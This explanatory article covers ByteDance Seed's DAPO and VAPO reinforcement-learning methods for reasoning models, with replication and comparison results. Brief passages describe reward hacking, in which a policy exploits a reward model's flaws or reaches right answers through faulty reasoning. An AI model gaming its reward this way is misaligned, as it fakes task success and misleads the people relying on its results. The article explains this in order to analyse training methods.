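# DAPO and VAPO: ByteDance Seed's reinforcement-learning algorithms for reasoning models

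## Background: PPO, GRPO and the DeepSeek result that others could not match

DAPO and VAPO are two methods for training a language model to reason at length by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Both come from ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Seed presented DAPO in March 2025 with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research and the University of Hong Kong (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), and VAPO in April (Yue and colleagues, 2025). DAPO, short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, makes four changes to GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. VAPO, short for Value-model-based Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization, returns to PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplified.

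The DAPO and VAPO teams both trained Alibaba's public model Qwen2.5-32B and reported scores of 50 and 60.4 out of 100, respectively, on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high-school students. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 with the same model, and ByteDance at first scored far lower.

### Rewards that a rule can check

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, so here the policy is the model being trained. A response is one complete output from the policy, including the reasoning and the final answer. In a long chain of thought, the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens.

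Each finished response receives a reward. For mathematics problems with known answers, a short program can assign it. Yu and colleagues give +1 if the final answer matches and -1 if it does not. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. The alternative is a neural reward model, a network that scores responses. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because a policy in long training tends to find flaws in such a network and collect high scores without solving the problem. Verifiable rewards suit a narrower range of tasks, however. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

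The model receives one reward, after the last token, and training has to turn it into an adjustment for every token in the response. It does this using the advantage, which measures how much better a response or token did than expected. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The expectation matters because a right answer is much more informative on a question the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate this expectation.

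### PPO: clipping and the value model

Generating long responses is expensive, so one would like to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, though, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates on the same data often changed the policy destructively. Their remedy starts from a probability ratio for each token:

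r_t = (probability of token t under the current policy) ÷ (its probability under the policy that wrote it)

PPO then maximises the average over all tokens of

min( r_t × A_t , clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t )

Here A_t is the advantage, and the clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2.

Suppose the old policy gave a token probability 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat after that. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. Because the objective takes a minimum, the limit is one-sided. If the probability of a token with positive advantage falls to 0.05, the unclipped ratio still applies and the gradient pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes the gradient that would push a token's probability past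 the limit, but updates from other tokens can still move it there. On the first update from a batch, every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect.

Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.70 with ε = 0.3, and -0.39 with no limit. The limit helped, but the evidence for 0.2 comes from networks with two layers of 64 units controlling simulated robots. In 2025 Yu and colleagues still described 0.2 as the default in most algorithms, though there was no strong reason to expect it to suit a model with 32 billion parameters choosing among many thousands of tokens.

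PPO usually estimates the expected reward with a value model, also called a critic. This second network takes a partly written response and predicts the final reward. If the prediction rises after a reasoning step, that step gets credit, so PPO can credit a good step even when the response fails. The usual formula for turning these predictions into advantages is generalized advantage estimation.

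Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepSeekMath* that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, which adds heavily to memory and computation, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. Guo and colleagues add that in long reasoning the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on, so a partial response is a poor guide to the outcome.

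DeepSeek's own comparison is less unfavorable to PPO than these arguments. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after tuning. This supports choosing GRPO because it is simpler to use and needs fewer resources, but it is little evidence of which approach could achieve better results with enough care. Yue and colleagues argue that value models have more potential if the problems of training them can be solved.

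### GRPO: a group in place of a value model

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, to do without the second network. For each question the policy writes a group of G responses, and their average reward serves as the expectation. The advantage of response i, with reward R_i, is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

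Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to a question and 4 are right. With rewards of +1 and -1, the mean is (4 − 12) ÷ 16 = -0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866. Each right response gets an advantage of 1.5 ÷ 0.866, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets -0.5 ÷ 0.866, or about -0.58. The 16 advantages sum to zero. If only 1 response were right, its advantage would be about +3.87, so each right response has more influence when right responses are rare. Rewards of 1 and 0, which DeepSeek used for mathematical answers, give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the two schemes.

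Every token of a response receives the same value. In a correct response of 10,000 tokens, a false start the model later abandoned gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. GRPO relies on averaging over many responses to identify which habits help.

The full objective averages the following over questions:

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t [ min( r_i,t × A_i , clip(r_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ) − β × KL ]

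The outer sum runs over the G responses and the inner sum over the |o_i| tokens of response i. The middle part is PPO's clipped term. The factor 1/|o_i| averages within each response before the responses are averaged together, so long and short responses carry equal weight. A token in a 500-token response therefore has twenty times the weight of a token in a 10,000-token response with the same advantage.

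The last term is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model from which training started. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Shao and colleagues estimate it at each token as x − log x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

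The penalty comes from training chatbots on human preferences, where the aim is to adjust behaviour without moving far from the starting model, but a model has to move far to learn to write long chains of thought. DeepSeek lowered the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 in the R1 work, where the team also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because the policy will diverge greatly from its starting point anyway.

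### The AIME test

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination consists of two exams a year, AIME I and AIME II, with 30 problems in total. According to LLM Stats' *AIME 2026*, every answer is an integer from 000 to 999, so a simple rule can mark it. Because a model's answers vary between runs, Yu and colleagues ran the model 32 times on the 30 problems from 2024 and reported its average accuracy, written avg@32.

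One problem is worth 3.3 points on this scale. With 960 attempts, random sampling gives a score a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, so a 17-point gap between two models is not sampling noise. The 3-point gap between 47 and 50 is less than one problem. Averaging over attempts does not remove the variation between training runs or the uncertainty from using so few problems. The problems have also been public since early 2024, so a model may have been trained on some of them before its reinforcement learning began. Such exposure affects absolute scores more than comparisons between methods applied to the same starting model.

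AIME no longer separates the leading systems. Vals AI has archived its *AIME* benchmark because scores have saturated; in its April 2026 ranking, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 98.13%, and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 scored 96.88%. Scores varied far more in early 2025. Guo and colleagues report AIME 2024 scores of 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 79.2 for its reasoning model o1 and 79.8 for DeepSeek-R1. The ByteDance teams' scores of 50 and 60 were well below the best even then, but they were of interest because the teams reached them by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a mid-sized base model (one with general pretraining but no further training).

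### DeepSeek's 47 points and ByteDance's 30

DeepSeek had shown in January 2025 that this could work on a very large model. It applied GRPO with rule-based rewards directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. To see whether a smaller model could learn the same way, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, code and science questions. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps. Each step was one update on 512 responses, so the run used more than five million responses.

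DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate 800,000 examples prepared largely with the help of its stronger models, and the model scored 72.6 without reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on a model this small needs enormous computing power and may still not match imitation.

In ByteDance's first attempt, Yu and colleagues ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and reached 30 points, a worse result than DeepSeek's. They traced the shortfall to several faults, including a rapid loss of variety in the model's outputs, noisy rewards and unstable training. Because others had also struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results, the team inferred that the R1 paper might have left out critical training details.

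The inference was reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The DAPO paper cites seven works to show that the wider community had difficulties, but two date from 2024, before R1 appeared, and a third is by members of the same ByteDance team. The comparison between ByteDance's score of 30 and DeepSeek's 47 was also not controlled. ByteDance trained only on mathematics, and DeepSeek measured accuracy differently, averaging 64 attempts per problem with other sampling settings. The difference in measurement alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap.

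DeepSeek has since disclosed many more details. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a version of the work published in *Nature* in September 2025, has a supplement that includes a comparison of GRPO with PPO and a section on training details. The preprint, revised in January 2026, lists settings for the Qwen run: 16 responses per question, at most 32,768 tokens per response, a learning rate of 0.000002 and a KL weight of 0.001.

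For the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues set the clipping parameter ε to 10, fifty times the usual value. The lower limit on the probability ratio, 1 − ε, is then −9, which has no effect because the ratio is never negative. The upper limit, 1 + ε, lets a token's probability grow to eleven times its old value before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. They call the setting crucial because too low a value cuts off learning from a significant number of tokens and degrades performance, while too high a value may make training unstable. The contributor list credits Zhibin Gou with proposing a large clipping range to improve GRPO.

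So at least one detail that DeepSeek considered decisive was not part of the standard recipe. It is still unclear whether this detail accounts for the 47 points, because the settings listed for the Qwen run do not include ε. ByteDance did not have this information, but its own failed runs had led it to suspect that the upper clipping limit was a problem.

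## DAPO: four changes to GRPO, and the open release

DAPO keeps GRPO's comparison among G responses to each question. Training maximises

(1 / Σ_i |o_i|) Σ_i Σ_t min( r_i,t × A_i , clip(r_i,t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A_i )

averaged over questions for which 0 < (number of right responses) < G.

The symbols mean the same as in GRPO, but the clip function has separate lower and upper limits. The condition on correct responses excludes questions where the policy's sampled responses were all correct or all wrong. DAPO divides once by the total number of tokens in the group, where GRPO averages within each response, and it drops the KL penalty. It also changes the reward for very long responses, which affects the formula through the advantage A_i.

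### Clip-Higher

In early experiments with PPO and GRPO, Yu and colleagues saw the policy's entropy fall quickly. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0.69 if two tokens each have a 50% chance of coming next, but 0.06 if one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. As the entropy fell, the responses in some groups became nearly identical. This matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the policy samples.

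The team traced part of the problem to the upper clipping limit. Because the limit is a ratio, it allows only a small increase in a rare token's probability. With the usual ε of 0.2, the update stops raising a token that starts at probability 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never stops it from rising. Common tokens can therefore become nearly certain while rare ones, some of which might start a new line of reasoning, stay rare.

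Clip-Higher raises ε_high to 0.28 and leaves ε_low at 0.2, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can now reach 0.0128. The limit resets with each new batch of responses, so the difference compounds. A token that rose to its limit every time would need 16 batches to get from 1% to 50%, compared with 22 under the old setting.

Yu and colleagues report that the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. This fits their explanation, though tokens with a probability above 0.83 can never hit the limit, which would lower the average anyway. Entropy also stayed higher and AIME accuracy improved after the change, which is more direct evidence. Clip-Higher adds 2 points in the paper's ablation, which introduces the techniques one by one.

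The team left ε_low unchanged because a higher value would let each batch further reduce the probability of tokens with negative advantages. They expected this to drive some probabilities to zero and shrink the range of tokens the policy can sample. This is hard to reverse because the policy has to sample a token before a reward can make it more likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this reasoning. Its theory and its experiments on small Qwen models show that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy, so loosening that limit would lower it.

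DeepSeek's experience is harder to reconcile with this, since its ε of 10 left R1's first reinforcement-learning stage with no lower limit. The small KL penalty may have given some protection, because it grows when the policy makes a token much less likely than the reference model does. The lower limit may also matter less than the DAPO team thought.

### Dynamic sampling

If all 16 responses to a question are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. Such a group takes time to generate but contributes no gradient, and all-right groups become more common as the model improves. When the policy solves a question 90% of the time, 19% of its groups of 16 are entirely right, and at 99% accuracy, 85% are. If every question in a batch of 512 were at 99%, only about 76 would contribute to the update, making it much noisier.

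Dynamic sampling drops the uniform groups and draws more questions until the batch is full of mixed ones. The DAPO team built its code on verl, an open-source reinforcement-learning framework. With the example settings in verl's *Recipe* (2025) for DAPO, the program draws 1,536 questions at a time, keeps 512 with mixed results and discards any surplus. If ten rounds do not fill the batch, it stops with an error. In the paper's ablation, dynamic sampling adds 8 points, more than any other technique.

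The selection also changes what the policy learns from hard questions. When the policy nearly always fails a question, most groups for that question contain only wrong responses and have no effect in GRPO. Dynamic sampling keeps only the groups that include a right response, and in those every wrong response has a negative advantage. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows mathematically that this sharply increases the average penalty for wrong responses to hard questions but barely changes the average push towards right ones. The paper argues that training becomes steadier but less efficient, because the policy learns mainly to avoid mistakes it has already made.

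### Token-level loss

Where GRPO gives every response in a group equal weight, DAPO gives every token equal weight. For a group of two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 10,000, the weights are:

| | GRPO's average | DAPO's average |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the 100-token response | 1/200 | 1/10,100 |
| Each token of the 10,000-token response | 1/20,000 | 1/10,100 |
| The whole 100-token response | 50% | 1% |
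| The whole 10,000-token response | 50% | 99% |

Yu and colleagues argue that, with GRPO's average, the policy learns too little from each step of a good long solution and receives too weak a penalty for bad long responses, which often contain gibberish or repetition. They found that response length and entropy both rose in an unhealthy way. Entropy can therefore also be too high, and the team found that a slow rise in entropy worked best.

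The drawback of token-level loss is that long responses dominate the update. The effect is stronger in the released code than in the formula. According to verl, the code averages over all tokens in a mini-batch (the set of responses used for one update), so questions that draw long responses also outweigh questions that draw short ones. Token-level loss added only 1 point in the ablation, but the team valued it mainly for making training more stable.

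### Overlong reward shaping

Training needs a maximum response length, so a response may be cut off before it gives a final answer. By default, the team gave these truncated responses a punitive reward. This adds noise, because sound reasoning can be penalized just for being too long.

Yu and colleagues first tried overlong filtering, which leaves cut-off responses out of the update. That raised the score from 30 to 36. They then introduced a gradual penalty, Soft Overlong Punishment, which they add to the reward of +1 or -1. For a response of |y| tokens it is

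- 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
- ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) ÷ L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max
- −1, if |y| > L_max

Here L_max is 20,480 tokens and L_cache is 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone and loses 0.5, so its reward is 0.5 if the answer is right and -1.5 if it is wrong. Even at the maximum length, a right answer scores 0, while a short wrong one scores -1, so the penalty never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one. In the ablation, the penalty improves the score by 3 points.

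### The rule-based reward and the training questions

Like DeepSeek, the team scored answers with a rule instead of a neural reward model to avoid reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits flaws in the scoring. According to the *DAPO* project page, the checking program converts the final answer to a standard form and compares it with the known answer as text. It does not examine the reasoning, so a faulty argument that ends in the right number still earns +1.

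Checking answers by comparing text works best when the answers are simple, so the team built DAPO-Math-17K, about 17,000 questions from the web and competition sites, all with integer answers. Where the original answer was not an integer, a language model rewrote the question so that it would be. Yu and colleagues judged most of the rewrites satisfactory.

One example in the DAPO paper is to find the smallest x that satisfies x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, with the answer given as 11 − 2√6. In the rewritten question, the answer has the form k − m√n and the task is to find k + m + n, which is 19. The original answer is wrong and should be 11 − 6√2, which can be found by completing the squares. The sum is 19 either way, so the error does no harm here, but it shows that a policy can earn the full reward with the wrong expression.

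Dropping the KL penalty makes the quality of the checking program more important. verl's guide to DAPO training (2025) says that a larger penalty curbs reward hacking but reduces exploration. DAPO gives up that protection and relies on the checking program. This seems reasonable for mathematics with integer answers, but less so for tasks where a program can check only part of what matters. Yu and colleagues write that their method can readily transfer to other tasks, but they test it only on mathematics and report no safety evaluation.

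### Which changes produced the 50 points?

In each round of the main experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 512 questions, and Yu and colleagues split these 8,192 responses across 16 updates. AIME 2024 accuracy rose from near zero to 50%. The *DAPO* repository lists AIME 2024 as the validation set, so the team was monitoring training on the same 30 problems it used for the final score. Choosing methods and settings by their results on the test problems tends to inflate the score somewhat.

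Two members of the team later repeated part of the ablation with the public verl code. The table shows both sets of scores. Each row adds a technique to the row above, with one exception, discussed below.

| Configuration | *DAPO* paper | verl runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | – |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | – |
| + Soft Overlong Punishment | 41 | 44 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 50 |
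| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 52 |

Each increase shows the effect of adding a technique to those already in place, which may differ from its effect alone. Overlong filtering and Soft Overlong Punishment, for example, both deal with cut-off responses. Filtering was added first and gained 6 points, and the penalty then gained 3. If the penalty had been added first, it might have produced the larger gain. Other techniques might work only in combination, in which case the whole gain would appear when the last one was added. The paper reports results for six of the 32 possible combinations of the five techniques.

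The table is also not strictly cumulative. According to verl, most experiments in the paper, including the best one, did not use overlong filtering, because it overlapped with the length penalty. The team must therefore have removed it at some point, but the table does not show where. The verl code leaves it out.

In the repeated runs, dynamic sampling adds 2 points instead of 8, and token-level loss adds 6 instead of 1. The 6-point figure is less reliable because some of the gain may come from a change of system. The verl runs that scored 50 and 52 both used 128 H800 GPUs and the same software, while the run that scored 44 used 128 H20 GPUs and older versions of PyTorch and vLLM, the program that generates the responses. verl's developers also warn that their software is not yet robust, and that one option for speeding up generation may reduce a model's performance for unknown reasons.

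The 2-point estimate for dynamic sampling comes from a cleaner comparison, but 2 points is less than one AIME problem, and each figure seems to rest on a single training run. The two sets of results do agree on the combined effect of token-level loss and dynamic sampling, which together add 9 points in the paper and 8 in verl. This is fair evidence that the pair helps, but it does not support the common reading of the paper, repeated in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, that dynamic sampling is the most valuable of the four changes.

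### Why half the steps is not half the compute

Yu and colleagues also report that DAPO passed DeepSeek's score of 47 points with half the training steps, where a step is one update of the model. Both teams used 512 responses per update, so DAPO's model also learned from half as many responses. That count excludes the responses that dynamic sampling generated and discarded.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that work with dynamic sampling usually counts only learning steps, though there can be several times as many sampling steps, for example five times. The ratio depends on how difficult the questions are. If the policy solved every question half the time, almost every group would contain both correct and incorrect responses and so be usable. If it solved every question 99% of the time, DAPO would have to generate 6.7 groups on average, or about 108 responses, to get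 one usable group of 16.

With verl's example settings, the policy generates at least 1,536 responses for every 512 it learns from. At 1,536 responses per step, half of DeepSeek's 10,000 steps would produce about 7.7 million responses, roughly 50% more than DeepSeek's whole run. This is only an illustration, because ByteDance obtained its score of 50 with internal code that may have used other settings. Other differences would reduce DAPO's compute. It limited responses to 20,480 tokens, against DeepSeek's 32,768, and it didn't need a reference model because it had no KL penalty. Neither paper gives the GPU hours for its 32B run, so it is unclear which used more compute.

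Yu and colleagues argue that the extra sampling need not slow training. In a system that waits for every response before updating, a few very long responses take up most of the time, and the system can generate additional shorter ones at the same time. In their test, dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner. Even if training takes no longer, the discarded responses still use computing power. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this objection and proposes predicting a question's difficulty before generating any responses to it.

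### What ByteDance released

The DAPO team released its training code, the DAPO-Math-17K questions, the checking program and the trained model's weights. It also published training logs, starting with the 44-point run's logs in March 2025. DeepSeek had disclosed far less about its own 32B run. The release let others examine DAPO's method in detail.

At first, however, the public code had not reproduced the main result. In April 2025 the team wrote in the *DAPO* repository that the score of 50 came from an internal version of the code with heavy engineering optimization. They had confirmed only the 44-point configuration in public verl and had not yet verified the script for full DAPO. By June, verl listed the full run at 52, with links to its script and training record. The public code had now reproduced the main result, although DAPO authors ran it.

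Others could also apply the code to different models. verl's *Algorithm Baselines* lists an AIME 2024 score of 36.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DAPO, but no GRPO score for comparison. *DAPO* appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

The legal terms of the release are unclear. An April 2025 listing of the *DAPO* repository shows a README but no licence file, and neither the README nor the project page states a licence for the data or the weights. Anyone who wants to build a product on them would need to clarify the terms first.

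## What other researchers found when they tested DAPO

Researchers adopted DAPO quickly, though more often in parts than as a whole. By October 2025, its separate clipping limits had become a widespread default, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta and several universities. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba and academic partners, notes that most researchers simply copy the upper value of 0.28. Others use most of the method. For example, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm, with the original clipping values and dynamic sampling.

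Companies also borrowed from DAPO. Khatri and colleagues describe the recipe for Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, as similar to DAPO's but with a different system for generating responses during training. MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, drops questions whose answers all score the same and averages the loss over all the tokens in each question's group of answers, but it replaces DAPO's clipped loss with a different one. DeepSeek has stayed with GRPO. These choices don't establish which parts of DAPO help, and controlled tests have given mixed results.

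### Tests on smaller models

Liu and colleagues tested several of DAPO's techniques separately on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, starting from PPO's clipped loss without a value model. They trained both base models and aligned models, which Alibaba had already trained further to reason and follow instructions. Each training set had 5,000 questions, and most runs capped responses at about 8,000 tokens. The team measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

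Clip-Higher slowed the loss of entropy in the aligned models and improved their accuracy. It hardly changed entropy in the base models, and their accuracy sometimes fell. This conflicts with the DAPO paper, where Clip-Higher added 2 points on a base model.

One likely reason is that clipping rarely affected Liu and colleagues' base models, where only about 0.3% of tokens hit a limit. Their batch size equals the number of responses generated in each round, which suggests they made one update per round. The policy would then have had little chance to move away from the version that generated the responses. ByteDance made 16 updates per round, and the limits matter more in the later ones. ByteDance's model was also at least four times as large and generated longer responses. The number of updates cannot fully explain the result, though, because the aligned models benefited under the same settings.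 Liu and colleagues think the base models were too weak to find better solutions even when the limit allowed more exploration.

The best limit also depended on the model. Among values from 0.20 to 0.32, the aligned 4B model did best at 0.32 and the aligned 8B model at 0.28. With the limit at 0.20, clipping often affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which tend to begin a new step in an argument. At 0.28 it affected fewer tokens, mostly common ones such as "is" and "the". This supports the DAPO team's view that the old limit held back tokens that start new lines of reasoning.

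Token-level loss helped the base models, but the aligned models usually did better with GRPO's average over each response. Overlong filtering helped when responses were limited to 8,000 tokens and did little at 20,000. At the longer limit, many of the cut-off responses were repeating themselves or failing to stop, so filtering them out spared little good reasoning from being penalized. This is hard to reconcile with the 6 points that filtering added in the DAPO paper, but it fits the DAPO team's decision to leave filtering out of most of its experiments.

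Liu and colleagues then combined two techniques in a method they call Lite PPO. It uses token-level loss, and it subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch. Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO. On the 4B model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving. This is good evidence that small base models do not need all of DAPO, but weaker evidence about a 32B model writing 20,000 tokens. The comparison also covered only base models, the kind of model that Clip-Higher had not helped.

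Dynamic sampling has also looked less valuable in outside tests than in the DAPO paper. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B. (This team is separate from the VAPO team, whose first author is also named Yue.) DAPO had the highest accuracy on the training questions, at 31.4% against 26.1% for GRPO. On new questions from the same collection, DAPO scored 26.5%, compared with 25.1% for GRPO, 26.8% for PPO and 28.1% for RLOO. RLOO is a simpler method that compares each response with the average of the others. Because of dynamic sampling, DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling added about 25% to computing time without improving accuracy.

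### ScaleRL and the performance ceiling

A method that learns quickly at first may stop improving early, so short comparisons can favour the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem. They trained an 8B model on mathematics questions, after first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning, and held back 1,000 questions to measure progress. To each run they fitted the curve

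R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the computing time spent, R(C) is the share of correct answers at that point, and R_0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the accuracy the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team's finished recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. On that curve, a run achieves about 70% of its total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000. Three repeated runs had ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

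The team compared DAPO's loss with two newer ones:

- GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, computes one probability ratio for the whole response and clips the response as a unit.
- CISPO, from MiniMax, never discards a token. It multiplies each token's gradient by the probability ratio, up to a cap.

Suppose a token has a positive advantage and its ratio is 1.5. With DAPO's usual limit of 1.28, the token contributes nothing to the update. With a CISPO cap of 5, it contributes with a weight of 1.5, and a token with a ratio of 7 would contribute with a weight of 5.

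CISPO and GSPO both reached substantially higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. DAPO's ceiling also depended on ε_high, rising as the team increased the setting and falling once the setting passed its best range. This is unusual, since many settings affect only how fast a model approaches its ceiling. CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO's performance also varied little once its limits were of the right order of magnitude, but several of its runs suddenly lost accuracy partway through training.

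But when Khatri and colleagues replaced CISPO with DAPO's loss in the finished recipe, the ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin. The main drawback was lower efficiency, with a B of 1.77 instead of 2.01 after the team refitted the curves to a common ceiling.

Both findings can hold because the loss comparisons started from different baselines. A training system usually generates responses with one program and updates the policy with another. Numerical differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so its ratio can move away from 1 even when the policy has not changed. Clipping can then discard a useful token because of this mismatch. ScaleRL reduces the mismatch by computing the model's final layer at higher precision. Adding this fix to an early baseline, whose loss resembled DAPO's, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, the same as the finished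 recipe's. Only the later comparison of losses included the fix. CISPO and higher precision therefore probably solve much of the same problem, so either adds little once the other is in place.

The early ceilings are also less certain, because those runs lasted only roughly 4,000 to 7,000 GPU-hours, compared with 16,000 for the later ones. The early runs were shorter because some designs became unstable. The results suggest that DAPO's loss can match CISPO's final accuracy in a well-built system with a well-chosen ε_high, but is easier to get wrong.

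Khatri and colleagues tested a modified form of dynamic sampling. Refilling a batch was slow in their system, so their version of DAPO used larger batches and dropped the uniform groups, in which every response earns the same reward. They think this slightly favoured DAPO because enough questions remained. In a separate test, dropping uniform groups without replacing them raised the performance ceiling. These groups contribute no gradient, so dropping them changes only the number by which the loss is divided. Some of the benefit that the DAPO paper credits to dynamic sampling may therefore be available without generating extra responses.

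Entropy was also a poor guide to results in the ScaleRL experiments. Two runs, with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses, lost entropy at almost the same rate, but the model trained with larger batches did much better on other benchmarks. Higher entropy does not by itself mean better reasoning, though preventing entropy collapse may still be necessary.

### Two meanings of "token-level"

Researchers use "token-level loss" for two different calculations: the average within each question's group in DAPO's formula, and the average over a whole mini-batch in the public verl code. Suppose a batch has two questions with 16 responses each, and the responses are 1,000 tokens long for the easier question and 10,000 for the harder one:

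| | Weight of the easier question | Weight of the harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each question's group (DAPO's formula) | 50% | 50% |
| Average over the whole batch (verl) | 9% | 91% |

Both calculations give equal weight to every token within the same question. Khatri and colleagues compared the two with GRPO's average over each response, and DAPO's formula reached the highest performance ceiling. In their finished recipe, however, switching back to GRPO's average changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

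Liu and colleagues give the formula for averaging within a group, but their description in words fits averaging over all samples, so it is unclear which version helped their base models. ByteDance's results are also hard to interpret, because the public code that reached 52 points does not follow the DAPO paper's formula.

### Later changes to clipping and to GRPO

CISPO's results suggest that the DAPO team was right to see the upper clipping limit as a problem, but that raising it to 0.28 only partly solved it. Yang, Lu, Ma and colleagues at Alibaba reached a similar conclusion in *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) by adding random noise to different parts of DAPO. Changing the size of each advantage by up to 20% had little effect on the best accuracy. Training collapsed when they applied the same noise to the probability ratio and used the noisy ratio to decide which tokens to clip. When the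 noise affected the size of the update but not the clipping decision, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 37% to 40%.

In further tests, the team traced the gain to tokens just past the limit, whose gradients the noise had sometimes restored. They then developed a method called Near-boundary Stochastic Rescue, which multiplies any ratio past the limit by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1 and keeps the token if the result is back inside. With an upper limit of 1.28, a token at 1.35 is kept about 24% of the time, and one above 1.42 is never kept. Adding the method to DAPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 35.8 to 40.8 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 37.3 to 43.7 on Qwen3-8B-Base.

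DeepSeek has changed GRPO in other ways. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still averages within each response and uses the same ε for both clipping limits, so it adopts neither token-level loss nor Clip-Higher. But it no longer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Other researchers had proposed this change in March 2025, under the name Dr. GRPO, because the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. For a group with 1 right response out of 16, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 48% of the total for a group with 8 right, compared with 23% without the division.

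DAPO kept the step of dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and it is unclear how much that matters. Khatri and colleagues got similar results whether they used the group's standard deviation, used the batch's, or skipped the division. Liu and colleagues found that skipping it made training more stable on easy questions, where nearly all rewards are the same, but made little difference on hard ones.

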